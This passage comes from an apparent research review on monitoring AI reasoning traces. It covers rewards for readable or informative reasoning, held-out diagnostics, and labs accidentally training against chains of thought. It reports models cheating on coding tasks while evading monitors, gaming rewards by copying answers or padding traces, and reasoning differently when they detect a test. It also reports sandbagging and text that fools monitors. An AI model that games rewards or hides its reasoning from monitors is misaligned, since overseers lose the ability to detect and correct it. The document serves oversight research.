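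Yan and Hewitt found a different way for an output reward to damage monitorability. Their models' behaviour changed, but much of the reasoning still followed the prompt. Yan and Hewitt suspected that the contradiction between prompt and reward might be responsible, so they repeated the word-limit experiment without stating the limit. Monitorability got worse for two of the models and better for the third, which tended to list many topics to cover in its answer. The problem can therefore occur without an explicit contradiction.

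Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model use the first training run to infer a description of what the reward really favoured. They then trained the original model again with that description in half of its prompts, using updates that taught it to produce the same reasoning without the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of outputs that exploited the faulty reward, up from 18%. It also raised more false alarms about models trained with the correct reward, particularly in a task where the model had to rate two responses.

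### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues try to keep reasoning informative by rewarding the mutual information between the trace and the output. Mutual information measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce, beyond what the prompt already reveals. For a question x, a trace z and an output o, they estimate it as

score = log π(o | x, z) − log [(1/K) × Σ π(o | x, zₖ)]

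The sum covers all K traces the model wrote for the same question, including z. The score is high if an output is much more likely after its own trace than after the others. Suppose there are four traces and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the score is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If every trace is "Output code", the output is equally likely after each one and the score is 0.

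Unlike a readability score, this measure depends on the trace and the output together. It needs no labels for good and bad behaviour, and there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade. Anwar and colleagues divide this measure by the output's length and cap it before adding it to the other rewards.

They prove that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring. Let Y be the property that an overseer wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats. The most that reading the trace can add to an ideal monitor's accuracy is

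√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the trace gives about Y beyond the prompt. If there is none, reading the trace cannot help. But the new reward measures information about the whole output, of which information about Y is only a part. A trace could reveal a program's variable names and structure without revealing that it cheats.

In the experiments, adding this reward to the task and monitor rewards kept the monitor accurate in the coding and maths tasks. The coding model stopped cheating during training, and the maths model never cheated. In the Lean task, cheating decreased but continued, and mutual information was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy. Coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 in coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 in Lean, while legibility stayed near 4. In maths, coverage rose only from 3.27 to 3.33, although the reward had prevented the cheating.

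The obvious way to exploit the reward is to copy the answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-OSS-120B, during training, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and average coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only 0.9% of traces, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game it. That may be too generous, because copying rose so sharply and the mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter. Legibility barely changed, from 3.94 to 3.96, so a readability score would not have revealed the copying.

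Private shorthand is another risk. Because the model itself calculates the probabilities, a code that only it understands would score as well as plain English. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative traces.

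They used this version to repair models whose reasoning had already become less monitorable. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor:

| Training after that point | Cheating | Genuine solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
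| Mutual information with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method reduced cheating and made the remaining cheating easier to detect, with few false alarms. Its traces were about as long as those in the second row, so length explains little of the improvement. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of what remained, which is far too much for it to be reliable.

Most of the improvement came from what Anwar and colleagues call replacement, in which the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. In revelation, the model keeps its behaviour but describes it more openly. A better monitorability score could reflect either, so developers also have to measure behaviour to tell which occurred.

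*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards openness more directly. It adds something to the prompt that may influence the answer, then uses separate calls to a language model to check whether the answer followed the influence and whether the trace gave it as a reason. The model earns 4 points if both are true, gets 0 if neither is, and loses 2 if only one is, which penalises both concealing an influence and falsely claiming one. However, a model earns more by following a misleading hint and admitting it than by ignoring the hint, so the reward could make the model easier to influence as well as more open about it.

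## Should readability metrics be kept out of training?

A developer can reward a readability score to make traces clearer, or use it to check whether training has made them less clear. Using the same score for both is hard. Once a model has learned to raise the score, a high value could mean that its traces are clear or that it produces text the judge overrates, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

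### The case for separation

Suppose one training run in five leaves a model with empty or misleading traces, and a diagnostic flags 80% of these bad runs and 10% of good ones. If the diagnostic has no influence on training, a run that passes has only about a 5% chance of being bad. Suppose instead that the developer rewards the model for passing, and it learns to pass whether or not its traces are any good. Every run then passes, so the chance that a passing run is bad is 20% again, unless the reward has made bad runs rarer. The developer can no longer use the diagnostic to find out whether it has.

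This argument holds even if the readability reward works perfectly. The developer can no longer use the score as evidence that it worked, because the score might have been just as high if the reward had failed.

There is also a particular reason not to train reasoning traces on these metrics. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning shapes a trace only indirectly, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Baker and colleagues' monitor relied on such content to detect cheating, and it caught almost none once they had trained a model against it.

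Readability scores can help diagnose problems in a model, though they aren't meant to detect cheating. In Jose's survey, harder questions led to less legible text, so a muddled trace can be a clue that a question is too hard for the model. A steady fall in readability over a training run is also an obvious sign of language drift. Rewarding readability would weaken both signals.

### The case for training on readability

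People who favour training on readability reply that unreadable traces are already a loss. With a metric kept out of training, the developer could detect that the traces had become gibberish, but the overseer still couldn't read them. Unreadable traces would also hurt users and the developers of smaller models.

Leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Yan and Hewitt rewarded only outputs, but their faulty rewards still produced traces that misled a monitor. Their models averaged 0.13 on a monitorability score that runs from 0 to 1, where random guessing would earn about 0.25. This result weakens the case for a blanket ban on shaping the trace, although it doesn't show that a readability reward would have helped.

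Supervised examples may be a gentler way to shape reasoning than a readability reward. DeepSeek gave R1 a readable starting style by having it imitate rewritten traces. Imitation involves no readability score to maximize, so it puts less pressure on the model to produce text that a judge wrongly rates as readable. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on strange reasoning text, one reader asks why developers don't filter traces for legibility before training on them. A respondent guesses that developers already filter lightly and see heavy filtering as risky.

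Another argument is that several varied measures are safer than one. Suppose each of three judges overrates 10% of bad traces. If their errors are independent, all three overrate only 0.1% of them, and writing clearly may be easier than finding one of those. But if all three overrate the same kind of padding, the figure could stay near 10%. Laban and colleagues' news simplifier, for example, produced sentence fragments that improved its scores on two readability formulas at once.

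Some defenders of training on every available measure accept that it leaves fewer independent checks. They compare it to raising children, since parents don't stop teaching good behaviour just to have a clean test of it later. The comparison is weak because parents see their children in thousands of situations that nobody designed as a lesson or a test. A developer who trains on every available measure would need to find that kind of evidence elsewhere.

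The best experimental support comes from *Learning to Be Monitored*, which rewarded models for disclosing what had influenced their answers. The training judge was a Qwen model. After training, three other monitors, two from different model families, scored the traces. The table shows how much reinforcement learning raised each model's monitorability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trained model | Qwen monitor | Llama monitor | GPT-OSS monitor |
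|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +2.8 | +5.0 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | +20.4 | +9.2 | +30.5 |

The gains were never largest under the Qwen monitor, which suggests that the models did not mainly learn to please a Qwen judge. The researchers also tried two methods based on imitation or token-by-token guidance from a teacher, and average scores rose for every combination of method, model and monitor.

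This is good evidence that training on a trace doesn't have to ruin it for other readers. But the reward was for disclosure, not readability, and the tests measured the same kind of disclosure that training rewarded. Results on some tasks got considerably worse. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement holds when a model is told to hide its reasons, which is when an overseer would need it most.

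### Rewarding some measures and reserving others

A compromise is to train on some measures and keep others for evaluation. The two groups should have different weaknesses, and the evaluation group should include measures that detect missing content, since that is the problem a readability reward is least likely to prevent.

Language consistency is a reasonable candidate for the reward if the model reasons well in the target language, and a person can easily check whether rewarding it has worked. Rewarding a judge's opinion of the whole trace is riskier because the judge may penalise unwelcome content.

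The held-out measure also must not measure the same thing as the reward. The legibility rubric from Emmons and colleagues already penalises text in the wrong language, so rewarding language consistency will raise that score almost automatically. Coverage is a better held-out measure in this case, because the rubric scores it as though an expert had already translated the trace.

Keeping a readability metric out of training means developers can't use it as a reward. They will be tempted to reward their best measure of readable reasoning, but that is also the measure most worth keeping out of training. If they have only one good measure, the case for keeping it out seems stronger than the case for training on it.

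 Readable examples can still improve the text, but nothing else would reveal whether the improvement was real.

### Candidate diagnostics

The ratings from Emmons and colleagues are the easiest to compute. A developer averages the judge's 0-to-4 ratings for legibility and coverage, then divides each average by 4 to get a percentage. Emmons and colleagues use only hard problems, because a model may not need its trace on easy ones.

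Emmons and colleagues tested five models, which scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Scores this close to the maximum leave very little room to detect an improvement, though a collapse would still be easy to see. They present the ratings as an early warning, not a replacement for tests against models that are trying to evade a monitor.

The coverage rubric would make a poor reward because a model could learn to claim that it had guessed when it hadn't. On multiple-choice questions, the rubric gives full marks if the model states in its trace that it picked an option at random, since that is an honest account of a guess. Emmons and colleagues recommend checking that such claims are rare.

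Roytburg and colleagues turn their test with weaker models into a measure called transfer utility. The basic score is the weak model's average accuracy when it continues the trace from each of many cut points:

transfer utility = (1/K) × Σ aₖ

Here K is the number of cut points and aₖ is the weak model's accuracy at cut k. With ten evenly spaced cuts, a trace scores 0.5 if the weak model succeeds from the sixth cut onwards, and 0.1 if it succeeds only once it has the whole trace.

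A trace that gives away the answer in its first line could score 1.0, so Roytburg and colleagues add a second measure. They record the cut at which the weak model first succeeds on each trace and calculate how evenly these points are spread:

spread = −Σ hₖ log hₖ / log K

where hₖ is the share of traces on which the first success comes at cut k. The spread is 0 if the first success always comes at the same cut, and 1 if it is equally likely at every cut. They also recalculated the basic score using only the parts of traces before the answer appeared. The ranking of models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the original.

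Transfer utility has two advantages as a held-out measure. It predicted how well weak monitors could verify traces on maths and logic problems, though less so on factual questions. It also didn't correlate with the scores of open-source reward models. A developer who trains on such a score therefore can't assume that traces will become more useful to a weak reader, and checking with a second reward model might not reveal the problem. A random number would also be uncorrelated with those scores, so the lack of correlation matters only because transfer utility is linked to how well weak monitors perform.

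OpenAI's evaluations come closest to what an overseer needs. The company announced them in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe how they work. Each evaluation asks a monitor to detect some property of the model's behaviour, and the basic score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 95% of the rest scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0.

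In some of the tests, the property is easy to establish from the outcome. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the task's tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of this in the trace. Other tests use maths and physics problems for which experts have listed every known route to the answer. When the model answers correctly, the monitor checks whether the trace follows one of those routes.

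The remaining tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. These are harder to score because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then have caused at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers in the second case. Guan and colleagues divide the monitor's detection rate by this share and cap the result at 1, so a monitor that flags 60% of those answers has an adjusted rate of 0.85.

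*Learning to Be Monitored* proves that this adjusted rate is an upper bound on how often the monitor catches answers that the hint caused. The true rate reaches this bound only if as many flags as possible fall on those answers. If the flags instead cover the 29% that the model might have given anyway, only 31 percentage points of flags remain for the other 71%, and the true rate could be as low as 0.43. For one model and task, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22. Developers can shrink the gap between the bounds by choosing questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint.

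Guan and colleagues also checked whether their evaluations could detect deliberate damage to monitorability. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first because its traces became much shorter. The length then levelled off, but monitorability kept falling, and some traces consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel".

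Guan and colleagues penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Results worsened on only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect that the topics seldom came up in training. They find it somewhat reassuring that the damage was narrow, but a developer with only a handful of evaluations could easily have missed damage this narrow.

### What "held out" requires

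A developer who leaves a metric out of the reward formula still optimises it if they use it to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), set the weight λ or filter training data.

Choosing a checkpoint by its readability score is the mildest form of the problem. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally readable, and random error in the score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The checkpoint with the highest score will look about 1.9 points better than it is, by chance. Tuning λ over many runs has the same effect. Filtering has a stronger effect because the model learns to imitate whatever passed the filter. When DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages or long paragraphs, it therefore optimised against those features, even though the filter was not a reward.

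Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh data removes the part of its score that came from luck. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this kind of luck can affect the choice of test questions. They sample 30 answers to a question with a hint or other change and 30 without, and they can use the question only if the change had an effect. But when there is no real effect, about half of the questions will appear to show one by chance. A stricter threshold removes most of these questions, but leaves those whose apparent effects chance has exaggerated most.

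Their solution is to use 60% of the samples to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40% to calculate the score. This changed the interpretation of one training run, in which a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) had seemed to show monitorability falling. With the new method, too few questions showed a real effect after about step 600 to give a reliable score. The apparent fall came from noise rather than from the model learning to hide its reasoning.

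Fresh questions don't fix a flaw in the judge, however. A judge that overrates padding will overrate it on the new questions too. A developer therefore needs both new data and a different kind of measure. *Learning to Be Monitored* used about 10% of its source data to choose checkpoints, then evaluated them on a separate benchmark with different monitors.

A second judge from the same model family may not be different enough to check the first. Emmons and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That makes it less likely that the results depend on one model's quirks, but the two models could share blind spots. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors and acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own reasoning models.

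Text aimed at a reward model can also fool a monitor that played no part in the reward. While monitoring OpenAI's frontier training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in a model's final response fooled their monitors. The text seemed intended to fool a reward model, and such text can also work on a monitor with the same weakness.

A diagnostic also becomes less reliable if a developer keeps adjusting the training until the warning disappears, because the adjustments may remove the warning without removing the problem. If the developer instead discards a failed run and starts again without using the result to guide any changes, a later pass is still good evidence. Keeping another measure in reserve for the final check would help, much as machine-learning researchers tune a model on one dataset and test it on another.

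### Plotting a training run

A developer can combine these precautions in a simple protocol. Before training, they choose a fixed set of questions, a metric to reward and at least one held-out metric with different weaknesses. They also decide how large a fall in the held-out metric would stop the run. Every few hundred steps, they test the current model on the questions and plot the rewarded metric, the held-out metric, accuracy and average trace length.

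The same plots are just as important for a comparison run without the readability reward, because training for correctness alone can also change the traces.

| Rewarded metric | Held-out metric | Accuracy | Length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady | The traces are clearer |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Steady | Rises | Padding |
| Rises | Falls | Steady | Falls | The model is leaving out steps |
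| Rises | Rises | Falls | Any | Clearer traces cost accuracy |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Any | The reward is damaging both text and reasoning |

The main sign of a Goodhart effect is that the rewarded metric keeps rising while the held-out metric falls relative to the comparison run. Both may rise at first, as the proxy and gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the held-out metric only stops rising, that is weaker evidence, because it may have reached its maximum. Steady accuracy is little reassurance, because the correctness reward can keep accuracy up while the text gets worse.

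Length should be plotted separately because it affects the other measures. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, average monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable fall midway through one of them, and these changes largely followed the length of the reasoning. A readability reward that caused padding might therefore raise a monitorability score for a while. Comparing traces of similar length would help separate the effect of length from the reward's other effects.

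The set of questions can also distort the curves. Emmons and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues score only traces that lead to right answers. As a model improves, it solves harder problems, whose traces may be less readable even if the model's way of writing hasn't changed. A developer can avoid this by comparing checkpoints only on questions that every checkpoint answered correctly, as Roytburg and colleagues did when they compared models. Traces for wrong answers should have a separate curve, because muddled text is often most informative when the model has failed.

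With 400 questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two checkpoints may just be noise unless it persists.

People should also read some of the traces, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A random sample shows what is typical, while the traces on which the rewarded and held-out metrics disagree most are the most likely to reveal an exploit. It is better to give readers a task, such as deciding whether a solution is correct, than to ask whether the text seems clear. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors this task, and the contractors' speed and accuracy revealed changes that could have gone unnoticed if they had only judged how fluent the text seemed.

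Even a careful plot can fail to show a rare change. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, makes this argument in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, which discusses a case at OpenAI similar to the Anthropic one described below. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of its traces and gets a lower reward only when it mentions them. The model could learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its average monitorability score would hardly change.

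The arithmetic supports Redwood. Even if those traces went from a perfect score to zero, an average on a 100-point scale would fall by only 0.1 points. Someone who read 500 random traces from before the change would have about a 60% chance of seeing no mention of such goals, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Automated searches for specific kinds of content can cover far more text, but someone has to think of what to search for.

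### What the laboratories do

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on chains of thought. It also promises to report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI also added results to the cards of several earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5.

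The word "strong" does not rule out weaker pressure. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI doesn't directly reward the style or content of reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they call the boundary "porous" because rewards for the final answer can also affect the reasoning. OpenAI also uses deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason about written safety rules and includes one round of selecting reasoning by its content.

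According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave Anthropic's reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

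None of these incidents involved a deliberate readability reward. But a grader with access to the reasoning may give higher scores to traces that look tidy or inoffensive, even if its instructions don't mention them. Redwood is mainly concerned that a developer can influence a measure through training while believing it is held out, and then trust the results.

Redwood Research suggests two ways to catch such errors. One is to inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the sample has a 99.98% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. The other is an automated test that can run on a much larger scale. It changes the reasoning in a finished episode, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. Redwood estimates that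 a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, which seems a small amount of work to protect a whole training run.

The effect of the exposures on Anthropic's models is unclear. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's models, and that these incidents aren't the main cause. He thinks a larger cause is that Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its output, so training on the output also shapes the reasoning. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought, which made the errors less serious than they would be for a company whose safety case depended on that monitoring.

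Some people take the readable English in Claude's reasoning traces as evidence that reasoning stays readable by default. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter objects that Anthropic's traces clearly show significant optimisation pressure. If so, the traces are evidence that training can keep reasoning readable, but not that it stays readable without that pressure.

The effects of this pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Redwood warns that if a developer uses an affected model's traces to start training a later one, the later model could inherit some of the same behavior. The metric may then be compromised even if the developer never used it to train the later model.

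The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to add little about how training shapes the model's reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, finds no meaningful differences between its training summary and those of earlier cards. The card includes tests of whether the model guards its goals during training, whether it mentions being graded, and how well it can control its chain of thought. These tests are useful, but they measure the finished model. To judge whether a readability score was kept out of training, an outsider would also need to know how often graders saw the reasoning and whether Anthropic used readability to select training examples.

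A model that recognises a held-out test could write clearer or more candid reasoning there than it does elsewhere, even if the test never influenced its training. Citing the same card, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge using evidence from inside the model linked a substantive choice to the model's awareness of being tested, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Developers should therefore also apply held-out metrics to traces from ordinary use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested.
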